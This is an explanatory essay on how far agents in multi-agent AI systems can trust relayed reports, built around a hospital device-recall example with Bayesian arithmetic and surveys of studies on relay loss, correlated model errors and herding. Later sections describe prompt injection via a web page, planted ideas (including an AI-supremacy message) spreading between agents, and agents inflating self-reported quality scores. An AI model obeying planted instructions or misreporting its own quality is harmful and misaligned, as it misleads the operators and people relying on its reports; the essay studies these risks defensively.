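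The inequality holds only if each agent writes its message from what it received, without outside information about the answer. Locke likewise was speaking of a claim with no other evidence behind it. If the coordinating agent opens the notice itself and reports what it found, the purchasing agent is one relay from the source instead of three, and its confidence should be 68% instead of 41%. A list of valid batch numbers can also help by ruling out a misreading. Both improvements come from new evidence, which the purchasing agent can use properly only if the message mentions it.

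Language models never meet the condition perfectly, because they learn much about the world in training. A summarizing agent may recognize a garbled manufacturer's name and fix it. The same knowledge can introduce errors when the truth is surprising, since the agent may "correct" a report of a real recall if it has only seen the product described as safe.

Another exception arises when the reader is far from ideal. A model may overlook one line in a sixty-page recall notice but understand a one-sentence summary, so it can learn more from the summary even though the summary contains less information about the recall. Tran and Kiela therefore predicted that several agents would do as well as a single agent when the single agent uses its context badly. When both had 500 thinking tokens, a single agent answered 39.0% of difficult questions correctly on average, and agents working in sequence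 answered 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the figures were 29.0% and 36.4%, but that budget was too small for either to reason usefully.

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat this as a trade-off: a relay helps the next agent by removing clutter and harms it by losing information it needs. They express the net gain as H(M | m) − βΔ, where H(M | m) is the amount of upstream material the message leaves out, Δ is the useful information lost, and β is a weight that is larger for more capable readers. In 18 comparisons across five sets of tasks and three models, relays that kept nearly everything relevant helped consistently, above all with the weaker models. When relays lost relevant information, the advantage shrank or reversed, especially with the stronger models. The formula is better for explaining such results than for forecasting them, because Yu and colleagues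 infer β from a model's capability rather than measuring it separately. It does suggest that a summary that loses some useful information may still help a purchasing agent built on a small model, but not one built on a large model.

An agent can also destroy information by reporting its own best guess instead of what it heard. Suppose the purchasing agent does this when it informs a warehouse agent. After a "recalled" message through three relays, it is only 41% confident of a recall, so it guesses that there is none, just as it would after a "not recalled" message. The warehouse agent gets the same message either way and learns nothing about batch 417, even though every agent has reasoned correctly. An agent in the middle of a chain should pass on what it was told, and if it also wants to give its own opinion, it should keep the two separate.

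### Losses that come early and then stop

All of these calculations assume that every relay does the same amount of harm. Measured chains rarely behave like that.

A constant rate of loss does not fit the library story, which shrank from 26 elements to close to its final level of about nine within 20 relays. The average loss over all 100 relays, which ended with 8.8 elements, implies that each relay kept 98.9% of what it received. At that rate, 21 elements would have been left after 20 relays. Using the faster rate of loss from the first 20 relays instead would predict practically nothing left by the hundredth.

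Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain acts as a filter and not as a slow erosion. A simple way to model a filter is to divide the details into durable ones, which always survive, and fragile ones, which lose a fixed share at each relay:

share remaining = s + (1 − s)rⁿ,

where s is the durable share and r is the chance that a fragile detail survives one relay. If s is 34% and fragile details have a half-life of three relays, 67% of all details remain after three relays and 35% after twenty, which is about the right shape.

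On this model, the longer a detail has lasted, the more likely it is to survive the next relay. A detail has an 86% chance of surviving the first relay. One that has survived three has a 90% chance of surviving the next, and one that has survived twenty has a 99.6% chance, because by then it is almost certainly durable. A twenty-first relay therefore gives little reason to lower confidence that the detail will last, though the detail may have been wrong from the start.

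In Zeng's chains with the small model and JSON, 80.0% of answers were right after one relay. If each of the next five relays had lost the same share, only 26% would have been right after the sixth, but 75.3% were. Of the facts that were correct after the first relay, 94% were still correct after the sixth, so the later relays lost little more than 1% each. One large loss followed by small ones fits these results best. A constant rate of loss worked tolerably for careful prose, where the first relay kept 96.2%. Six such relays would leave 79%, and the measured figure was 82%.

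Chains can also lose accuracy faster than their first relay suggests. In the study of delegated planning that Zeng cites, accuracy started at 90.7% and fell to 22.5%, whereas five successive losses of 9.3% would have left it at 61%. When each stage turns its input into something new, a small early mistake can make a later stage's job impossible.

An operator who can run the whole chain should therefore send notices with known answers through every agent in order and count the mistakes at the end, rather than extrapolate from one relay. The count includes the effects of shared blind spots and uneven losses, so the operator doesn't have to model them, and it gives the two rates that Bayes' rule requires. For example, suppose the chain correctly reports 86% of real recalls, much as in the original example, but produces no false alarms on 300 batches that are not under recall. The false-alarm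 rate is then very probably below 1%, which makes the likelihood ratio at least 86. A "recalled" message would raise the purchasing agent's belief from 10% to at least 90%, compared with 41% under the assumption of equal errors.

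## Weighing several chains that agree

A chain of three relays leaves the purchasing agent only 41% confident that batch 417 is under recall, and each further relay lowers that figure. A second, independent chain that reaches the same answer can restore the lost confidence. Hadith scholars may raise a report's grade when independent chains support it, and Hooper calculated the effect of such agreement in a 1699 essay.

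### Hooper's witnesses and Condorcet's voters

If one witness gives you five-sixths of certainty, one-sixth is missing. In Hooper's second proposition, another equally credible witness who agrees supplies five-sixths of the missing part. That leaves 1/36 missing, so the two together give 35/36, and a third raises this to 215/216. The same rule also applies to long chains that agree. In Hooper's example, a story's credibility falls to a half after 240 years of retelling, but rises to 1023/1024 if nine other equally weak lines of tradition carry the same story.

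All this assumes that the witnesses fail independently. Hooper's figure of 35/36 is the chance that at least one of the two is right, before anyone knows whether they agree. On a yes/no question that starts as an even bet, both will be right 25 times in 36 and both wrong once, so when they agree they are right 25 times in 26. On the same kind of question, a half-credible chain is no more reliable than a coin toss, so agreement among ten of them is no evidence about a recall.

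As with single chains, Hooper's arithmetic suits open-ended questions far better. If the manufacturer has recalled one of its 1,000 batches, and two separate chains that are each right only half the time both answer "417", that answer is 99.9% likely to be correct. Two chains that had gone wrong separately would hardly ever name the same batch. (Look-alike numbers such as 471 are again the exception.)

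The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies the idea to votes. It assumes that each voter answers a yes/no question, has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and errs independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If voters are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time among three voters and about 98% among 101. If voters are right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right.

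These results require the agents' mistakes to be independent, meaning that one agent's error doesn't make the same error more likely in another. Accurate agents will often agree just because they are accurate, and that does no harm.

### Followers who add nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the extreme case in 2001, while asking how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. A guru has many followers who believe whatever the guru says. Should their number impress the novice? The value of one follower's agreement, once the guru has spoken, is a likelihood ratio:

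P(the follower agrees, if the guru is right) / P(the follower agrees, if the guru is wrong).

If a follower would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, both probabilities in the ratio are 1. The ratio is then 1, so even a thousand such followers leave the odds unchanged. The coordinating agent that forwards every summary is such a follower, like Lackey's Bill.

Few followers are that passive, and Goldman's argument allows for this. If a summarizing agent passes on every true recall but stops 40% of the false ones because it notices that their batch numbers don't exist, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than the ratio of 19 that comes from reading the notice. Jennifer Lackey objects similarly that people who depend on an expert may still monitor that expert and be ready to stop believing them.

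David Coady (not the Coady who gave the telephone bill example) objects that choosing whom to follow can take skill. If many sensible people have separately picked the same guru, that is some evidence that the guru is reliable, even if they then believe everything the guru says. This seems right about people, but an orchestrator usually assigns a summarizing agent its search agent. And once the purchasing agent has a measured error rate for the search agent, knowing that others rely on it adds very little.

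### Two summaries of batch 417

Suppose two summarizing agents each tell the purchasing agent that batch 417 is under recall, and every relay has a 5% chance of reversing the answer. If each summarizer worked from a different search agent, there are two separate chains of two relays, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5. Independent ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is about 91, which raises a 10% prior to 91%.

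If both summarizers read the same search agent's report, the ratios no longer multiply. Two "recalled" messages can arise in two ways: the search agent wrote "recalled" and both summarizers kept it, or it wrote "not recalled" and both reversed it. For a batch that is under recall, the probability is

0.95 × 0.95² + 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.8575.

For any other batch, it is

0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475.

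The ratio is about 18, and belief reaches only 67%.

| Summaries that say "recalled" | Separate search agents: ratio and belief | One shared search agent: ratio and belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5, 51% | 9.5, 51% |
| 2 | 91, 91% | 18.1, 67% |
| 3 | 865, 99% | 18.9, 68% |
| Any number | No upper limit | Below 19, 68% |

The ratio in the last column can't exceed 19, however many summarizers the operator adds. Their agreement can at most establish what the search agent wrote, and that message alone has a ratio of 19. The second summary is still useful because it guards against a slip by the first, but the third adds almost nothing.

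Even the separate chains rely on the same notice. Their agreement can confirm what the notice lists, but if the manufacturer printed the wrong number, both chains will repeat it.

### Why separate agents make the same mistakes

A shared search agent is the easiest form of dependence to find, because a good provenance record will show it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes two others. Agents built on the same base model, or with similar training or prompting, can make the same mistake without any contact. Agents that see one another's answers may move towards what the group seems to think. Agents can also depend on the same documents. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies this in trading agents by varying how much the texts they retrieve overlap.

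Copies of one model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where questions had more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed on errors more often.

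The baseline is a little too low, since some wrong options are tempting and people choose the same ones too. More troublingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for developer and architecture. An operator who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that make the same mistakes.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, the three count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The paper compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for humans, but the human figure comes from other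 research.

Newer models still have this problem. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a December study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight models agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Between them, they failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers found. Human reviewers can be wrong too, so these figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy.

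Shared blind spots do less damage when agents are looking for faults, because only one of them needs to notice each fault. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, although Litvak did not count false alarms. All seven errors they missed were omissions, made by deleting something from a paper. More readers of the same summary would likewise be unlikely to notice that it omits the condition about charger B.

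### When agents see one another's answers

Agents can discard good evidence by reasoning correctly about what others have reported. In the standard model of a cascade, set out in *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), agents report in turn, and each sees the earlier reports. Suppose each agent has private evidence that is right 70% of the time about a yes/no question, and both answers start out equally likely. The first agent reports what its evidence indicates. The second does the same, because if its evidence conflicts with the first report, the two are equally strong, and the model assumes that an agent then follows its own evidence.

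If the first two reports match, the third agent should repeat them even if its own evidence points the other way, since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its report then doesn't depend on its evidence, so the fourth agent and every later one are in the same position. If the first two reports differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third agent.

Two agents are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. The cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, and a hundred agents who all agree provide exactly as much evidence as two. If the hundred had answered privately, their majority would almost never have been wrong. The private evidence is lost because agents pass on only their conclusions, as when an agent in a chain reports only its best guess.

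Language models can herd strongly, though they don't follow this model exactly. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, gave 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four titles, read those songs' lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents had no information about one another's choices. In the rest, they saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and in half of those groups the most popular songs also came first in the list.

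Every model's recommendations shifted away from its choices in isolation. For all 13 models, when the popular songs came first in the list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to isolated agents did. On average, the models departed from independent judgement about four times as much as people did in a similar 2006 experiment, and nine times as much when agents saw only the counts. The comparison is loose, because the people heard real music and downloaded it. Reasoning models herded less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

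Hashemi and colleagues could not measure lost accuracy because no song is the correct one to recommend. The experiments by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, described in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, had no correct answer either. Agents saw everybody else's choices and chose again, and most models drifted towards the more popular option without being asked to agree. The more capable models could keep groups of 1,000 or more in agreement. That may be useful when a group just needs to settle on something, but agents reading a recall notice could lose evidence by going along with the majority.

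Models seem to conform more when they are uncertain. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) found that when uncertainty was high, models gave public signals a weight of more than 1.55 and their own private signals 0.81. At lower uncertainty they gave too little weight to both. So an agent with a blurred scan is the most likely to adopt its colleagues' batch number, and its agreement is the weakest evidence. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), even ambiguous public signals led agents to abandon otherwise reliable private judgements, and groups converged on answers that their members had not privately supported.

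Talking can also help. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents and found that exchanging messages improved their accuracy on mathematics questions, because agents with the right answer influenced the others most. The steps of a correct solution can persuade other agents, but they have no similar reason to prefer a correct batch number to an incorrect one unless somebody produces the notice. Even on hard problems with definite answers, *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that teams of ten copies of a small model did worse in unguided debate than when each copy corrected its own work alone.

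A wrong consensus can also survive correction. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) models a shared memory with 16 entries for the same fact, 14 of them wrong. Ordinary updates replace a random entry with the majority view of three other random entries, while each check replaces a random entry with the truth. On average, nine checks are enough to reduce the wrong entries to half the total. But the system needs 23 checks for a 95% chance of eventually recovering, because some checks hit entries that are already right and the remaining errors can spread again. Gupta recommends reading the source once and overwriting all 16 entries, if the software allows it. An operator who finds that the recall report was wrong should likewise correct every agent's notes at the same time.

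### A fact that only one agent has

Counting votes goes badly wrong when most voters have seen the same evidence and one has seen something else. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and these decided the choice in favour of the better one. The agents talked and then voted.

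Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 trials. The other models, all earlier or smaller Claude models, ranged from 17% to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would have reached 31%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could do the reasoning. The groups either failed to bring out the decisive facts or didn't press them once a consensus had formed.

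In a companion test, a listening agent relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The two tests call for opposite responses to a report that stands alone. A listener that dismisses every such report will resist the liar but will also ignore the one colleague who has read this morning's recall notice, while a listener that accepts them all will heed that colleague but also believe the liar. Anthropic concludes that adjusting a model's general level of trust would fix one failure and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, though, so a model can improve at telling the two situations apart.

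The purchasing agent should therefore find out what each agent has seen before counting how many agree. Suppose three agents say that batch 417 is fine because they all checked last month's stock list, and a fourth says that a notice came out this morning. The three agreeing reports should count as a single report that is older than the notice.

### Testing whether chains are independent

Asking the agents themselves whether their checks were independent is a poor test. In one exchange from Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent found that it couldn't reach the web, and a second agreed and announced "two independent agents, two independent checks, same conclusion". They were right that time, but other teams failed after similar exchanges because a member that did have web access hadn't discovered it.

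It is better to start with the provenance records. An operator can trace two records back to their last shared entry and treat everything before it as a single witness. If that entry is the search agent's, the limit is 19. A gap in either record may hide a shared agent, so chains with gaps shouldn't count as separate.

The content of the messages can help too. Different wording proves little, since a language model will happily rephrase one report in two ways, but if both summaries give the same wrong date for the notice they very probably come from one text. *ECMR* (2026), a method for controlling discussions between agents, turns the comparison of evidence into a score for the risk of false consensus:

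risk = g(1 − H)(1 − I).

Here g measures how far the answers have converged, H measures how varied their support is, and I measures how independent the evidence is. The score is high only when agents agree on an answer for the same reasons and from the same evidence, so unanimous agreement on a copied argument remains suspect.

Neither method will find a blind spot that two models share from training. An operator needs cases with known answers to find one. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements and asked three small models whether the results were true. They used each model's error rate to calculate how often all three would accept the same false statement if their errors were independent. The actual rate was 3 times as high for altered numbers and 18 times as high for altered names. A rule that triggers a second look when models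 disagree would have missed all of these cases. When the same models could read a trusted reference text, the unanimous errors disappeared.

The test also works for the recall chains. Each chain of two relays raises a false alarm on 9.5% of batches that are not under recall. Two separate chains would both raise a false alarm on about 9 of 1,000 such batches, and two chains that share a search agent would do so on about 48. An operator can also count how often two chains disagree. Separate chains should give different answers for about 17% of these batches, and chains that share a search agent for about 9.5%. Two chains that each make many mistakes but almost never disagree are probably making the same ones. The test batches have to resemble the real ones, and Zhou and Lin warn that results go out of date as the claims change.

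Keeping agents independent is easier than measuring how independent they are. An orchestrator can collect each agent's answer and evidence before any agent sees another's. It can also give the agents different sources, such as the manufacturer's notice and a regulator's database.

### When the recipient cannot tell

Often the purchasing agent will have two matching summaries and no record of where they came from. If a shared search agent is as likely as not, the purchasing agent should average the probabilities of getting matching messages with and without one. Matching "recalled" messages then arrive for 83.8% of recalled batches and 2.8% of others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 30 and a belief of 77%. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 18 and 91, would give about 54 and a belief of 86%. That is too high because it gives the two arrangements equal weight, even though most false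 alarms come from the shared one.

If the agent can't estimate how likely the two chains are to be separate, the cautious way to weigh the evidence is to assume that the second summary copies the first, which leaves belief in the fault at 51%. That assumption may not be safe when deciding whether to place the order, because buying a faulty device could do more harm than delaying a sound one. If the agent would delay the order at either 51% or 91%, it doesn't need to find out whether the chains are separate.

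Where the answer does matter, the operator may want to pay for another opinion, but the cheapest one is usually a poor choice. *Before Agents Act* (2026) proves that if the only independent verifier costs more than a full set of linked ones, a system that minimizes cost will choose only linked ones. It therefore makes independence a requirement that a set of verifiers must meet before the system compares prices. For batch 417, a third summary of the same search report would cost almost nothing and raise belief from 67% to 68%. If a second search agent opened the notice itself and also reported a recall, its ratio of 19 would raise belief from 67% to about 97%.

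## Allowing for agents that lie or have been manipulated

The 97% figure for two search agents that agree assumes that agents make only accidental errors. But a rival manufacturer might want buyers to think that batch 417 is under recall, and might find a way to make an agent report a recall whatever the notice lists. The seller of the batch might want buyers to think that it isn't under recall.

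### One compromised relay in a hundred

Accidental errors scatter, while manipulated reports all favour the claim that somebody wants people to believe. Suppose a report passes through five relays that copy perfectly, except that each has a 1% chance of being under the rival's influence. An agent under that influence always writes "recalled". (The 1% is an assumption, like the error rates in the earlier examples.)

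A recalled batch then always produces the message "recalled". A batch that is not under recall produces it whenever the rival has reached at least one of the five agents, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The likelihood ratio is therefore

1 / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 20.4.

The agents already copy perfectly, so only a shorter chain or better-protected agents would raise this ratio. The limit is 100 for a single relay and 10.5 for ten.

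The message "not recalled" doesn't have this problem. No agent under the rival's influence would write it, and the others make no mistakes, so it proves that there is no recall. The table compares manipulation with accidental reversals, again starting from a 10% prior.

| What can go wrong at each of five relays | Ratio for a recall after "recalled" | Belief in a recall | Ratio against a recall after "not recalled" |
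|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of an accidental reversal | 19.8 | 69% | 19.8 |
| 1% chance of compromise by the rival | 20.4 | 69% | No limit |
| Both | 10.2 | 53% | 19.4 |

Accidental errors and compromise each weaken a report of "recalled" by almost the same amount. When the relays already make accidental errors, adding the rival halves the strength of "recalled" but barely affects "not recalled".

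The difference is much larger for an open-ended question. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled exactly one of its 1,000 batches, and the purchasing agent asks which. If each relay has a 1% chance of accidentally substituting a random number, the answer "417" is right about 95% of the time after five relays. Now suppose each relay instead has a 1% chance of being controlled by a rival who always wants 417 named. Across 1,000 cases, one for each batch that could have been recalled, the purchasing agent would receive "417" once because it is true and about 49 times because of the rival. The answer then has only a 2% chance of being right.

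That holds only if the purchasing agent knows which batch the rival wants to discredit. If it knows that somebody may be interfering, but every batch is equally likely to be the target, planted numbers are spread across batches just as accidental ones are, and its confidence should go back to about 95%. So what the recipient knows about people's interests can matter more than what it knows about the agents. Agreement between two chains is also weaker evidence, because a rival who can reach both will have them name the same batch.

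### Telling a clumsy agent from a dishonest one

A lying agent and an honest agent that has been misled can send the same messages, so the calculation treats them alike. Raja follows the hadith scholars in grading precision, which covers incompetence, separately from integrity, and counts resistance to manipulation as part of integrity. A source that plants instructions for AI systems fails on integrity, even if the rest of its content is accurate.

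An operator can look for dishonesty by checking whom an agent's mistakes favour. Suppose an audit finds 20 mistakes about recalls, and 18 of them help the same manufacturer. If accidental mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt that manufacturer, at least 18 would help it in only about one in 5,000 such audits. But an honest agent's mistakes can also be lopsided, because a model that tends to fill in the usual answer will omit many real recalls and invent few. The operator should therefore check whether the agent omits recalls more often for this manufacturer than for others.

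### How planted text travels

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material that a model will read, hoping that the model will obey them. Suppose the search agent reads a web page about the recall that includes an instruction for AI systems to list batch 417 as recalled. The agent can treat the instruction as part of the page's contents and either ignore it or mention it as suspicious. But if the agent obeys, its report will look like any other, and the summarizing agent, which never sees the page, will receive the claim as a colleague's finding.

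The search agent might also copy the sentence into its report, where any later agent could obey it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research, describes malicious prompts spreading this way through ordinary dialogue between agents.

Planted text does more damage when an agent reads it as an instruction than when it reads it as a report. The purchasing agent can give a report a probability of 69% and allow for the chance that it is false, but it can't do this with an instruction, which isn't true or false. A false report about batch 417 also misleads agents only about batch 417, whereas an instruction can affect anything the agent has permission to do, including what it tells the next agent.

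### Measured rates of spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that, once an agent adopts them, lead it to pass them on. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread a cause. Another agent counted as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the cause by the end. A message promoting AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless causes spread more easily, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did take up whale conservation.

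Far fewer agents adopted the cause when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary, but the researchers had selected the messages used here for direct contact. In a second setting, pairs of agents met briefly and then lost everything except their files. Messages selected for this setting could pass through ten hops with their content mostly intact.

Other messages kept spreading while their content changed. One began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and later became a note about the Linux systems the agents ran on. The recipient of such a message can't tell from its wording what the original sender wanted. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited, partly because a brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

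*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how often assistants adopted planted content after reading a file that contained it. The rate was 69% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 76% for Kimi-K2.6, 94% for GPT-OSS-120B and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Infections still grew slowly, by about one agent every two time steps, because assistants only occasionally came across infected files. In a chain, every agent has to read the message before it, so infrequent exposure no longer limits the spread. If the 69% rate applied to the recall report, planted content would get through three agents about a third of the time.

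Subtler influences may fade. *Contagion Networks* (2026) followed an evaluating agent's preferences along a chain of three agents and found that only about 1% of their strength remained after three hops, probably because a preference contains no instruction to pass it on. In *ValueFlow* (2026), a planted shift in values also died out quickly among less susceptible agents, but it persisted through layers of highly susceptible ones.

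### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January and uses to train its Claude models, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should weigh, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and users. The constitution classes documents, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email with instructions in it, Claude should take their presence into account but not simply follow them.

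The same rule covers other agents. When Claude coordinates subagents, what they return is a conversational input. Claude should be courteous to outside agents if they are courteous, but it doesn't have to do what they ask and may treat them with suspicion if they show ill intent. Claude should decide how much to believe an input based on its source. It can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This approach to belief is closer to local reductionism than to a general presumption of trust.

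A coordinating agent counts as an operator or user for its subagents, so they should give weight to its instructions, but those instructions may rest on planted information. Suppose the coordinating agent believes a planted sentence in a summary and tells its subagent, the purchasing agent, to buy the rival's device. The purchasing agent now has an instruction from a principal. It would be following the rules correctly if it bought the device, and only the coordinating agent could have prevented the purchase.

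OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, uses a ranking called the chain of command. The original version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already required models to treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as information. The 2025 version put untrusted text at the bottom of the ranking, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A report that arrives as a tool's output should therefore still have no authority of its own.

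The October version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, and it prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Memories need such guidance because planted text can remain in memory after the session in which an agent read it. The document sets out aims, however, and *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

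Both companies' rules are mainly about whose instructions a model should follow. A model that follows them perfectly won't obey an instruction on a web page to cancel an order, but it may still cancel the order if it believes a planted report of a recall.

### Choosing the agent that rates itself highest

An agent can also mislead others about its own quality. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores accurately, and three added 0.35 to 0.45 to theirs, which put their claims above everyone else's. Over 100 tasks, picking an agent at random gave an average quality of 0.68. Picking the agent with the highest self-reported score always selected one of the three exaggerators and gave an average of 0.55.

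Information about an agent made the choice worse than having none, which Prakash calls the provenance paradox. This happened because the rule was to take the highest claim, which rewards whoever exaggerates most. A purchasing agent with two conflicting reports would make the same mistake if it believed whichever agent claimed to be more certain.

The effect depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. In a wider test, self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 settings, mostly those where at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and exaggerated moderately or greatly. In the other settings, self-reports could still be useful, though they never did as well as verified scores. Verified scores gave 0.95 in the main simulation, but Prakash's program supplied the true quality figures, so this is what perfect verification would achieve.

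A small test with real models gave a weaker result. A version of Claude Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences claimed the highest quality and was chosen for every task. It averaged 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for random choice. Choosing the verified best model also scored 9.30, and there were only ten tasks, so the test gives no evidence that verification helped.

Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), found that agents combining several reports did not give significantly better answers when they had accurate provenance, including confidence scores, and gave worse answers when the provenance was unreliable. Prakash therefore wants every quality score to have a label showing whether the agent claimed it, the system observed it, or an outside body tested it. These labels are also claims, and Prakash has not yet built a way to authenticate them.

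### Exploiting the hearer's reasons for trust

*Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) offers a general account of such abuses. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that public claims rest on chains of testimony and inference, certification by institutions, and unstated trust. People and AI systems can gain by distorting, omitting or inventing information, or by keeping it deliberately vague. Manipulators exploit the commitments and entitlements that normally make a claim trustworthy, and Moldoveanu and Baum think that familiar ideas such as echo chambers and the spread of misinformation don't capture this.

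Those terms belong to Brandom's account of assertion as a commitment to give reasons. A hearer who sees a chain of agents that looks complete assumes that at least one of them could give reasons for the report. The manipulator benefits from that assumption without having to give any.

Deliberate vagueness is especially hard to catch. Suppose the seller's agent writes, "No recall affects the units in our main warehouse." If batch 417 is in another warehouse, the sentence is true, and a program that compares it with the recall notice will find no error. The purchasing agent can still treat the wording as evidence. If agents with nothing to hide word it that way 5% of the time, and agents hiding a recall do so 50% of the time, the wording multiplies the odds of a hidden recall by ten. The purchasing agent should then ask directly about batch 417.

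Omissions are even harder to interpret, because honest agents constantly drop details, as they did with the library story. Similarly, an entry may be missing from a provenance record because of a software fault or because someone was trying to prevent an audit. Moldoveanu and Baum focus on the second possibility and outline ways to audit chains of inference to find and repair breaches of trust.

### Whether the presumption of trust survives

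Under Presumptive Right, does knowing that some agents are compromised count as a defeater for every message?

A defender of the presumption can answer that people reasonably ask strangers for directions even though everyone knows some strangers lie, so a doubt has to bear on the message at hand. The calculation supports this. The possibility of a rival who wants people to believe in a recall gives no reason to doubt a report of "not recalled", and even a report of "recalled" is still useful evidence. A complete defeater would return belief in the recall to 10%, but belief is still 69% with a 1% chance of compromise at each of five relays, and 21% with a 10% chance at each.

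An agent that rejects every suspect message also rejects true warnings. If 100 of 1,000 batches are under recall, the five relays deliver 100 true reports of a recall and about 44 planted ones. A purchasing agent that ignored them all would avoid about 44 unnecessary delays but miss 100 recalls. The Copperhollow simulation could not show this drawback because its distrusting workers had no true reports to reject.

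The reductionist's best reply is that a manipulator removes the signs that would give reason for doubt. A recipient that waits for such a sign is therefore protected mainly against careless manipulators. It also can't tell a chain with 44 planted reports from one with 369, the number that a 10% chance at each relay would produce. To know which messages to suspect, it has to know who would gain from them and how exposed the agents are to manipulation. The reductionist will say that these are the positive reasons that the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

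The anti-reductionist can accept most of this. Knowing who profits from a recall is ordinary background knowledge, like knowing that it doesn't snow on Miami Beach, and a hearer can have it without knowing the speaker's track record. A reductionist who has no evidence about the agents' honesty has to withhold belief from every report, including the 100 true ones in either chain.

The presumption of honesty seems to hold for reports that nobody would gain by faking, and for reports that go against the interests of whoever could have interfered. If a report benefits someone with access to the chain, the recipient needs evidence of honesty. This is a large concession to reductionism, because the messages people will take the trouble to falsify tend to be important.

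How much evidence an agent needs also depends on what a message asks for. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to be less wary of unverified content that claims to come from an operator or Anthropic if it asks for more caution, since Claude would usually accept such a request from a user anyway. Similarly, the purchasing agent could pause an order on a doubtful warning but require better evidence before acting on "the recall has been withdrawn". This works only while false warnings are rare and pauses do little harm. If any warning were enough to pause an order, a rival could keep the hospital from ever buying the device.

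### What evidence of honesty would look like

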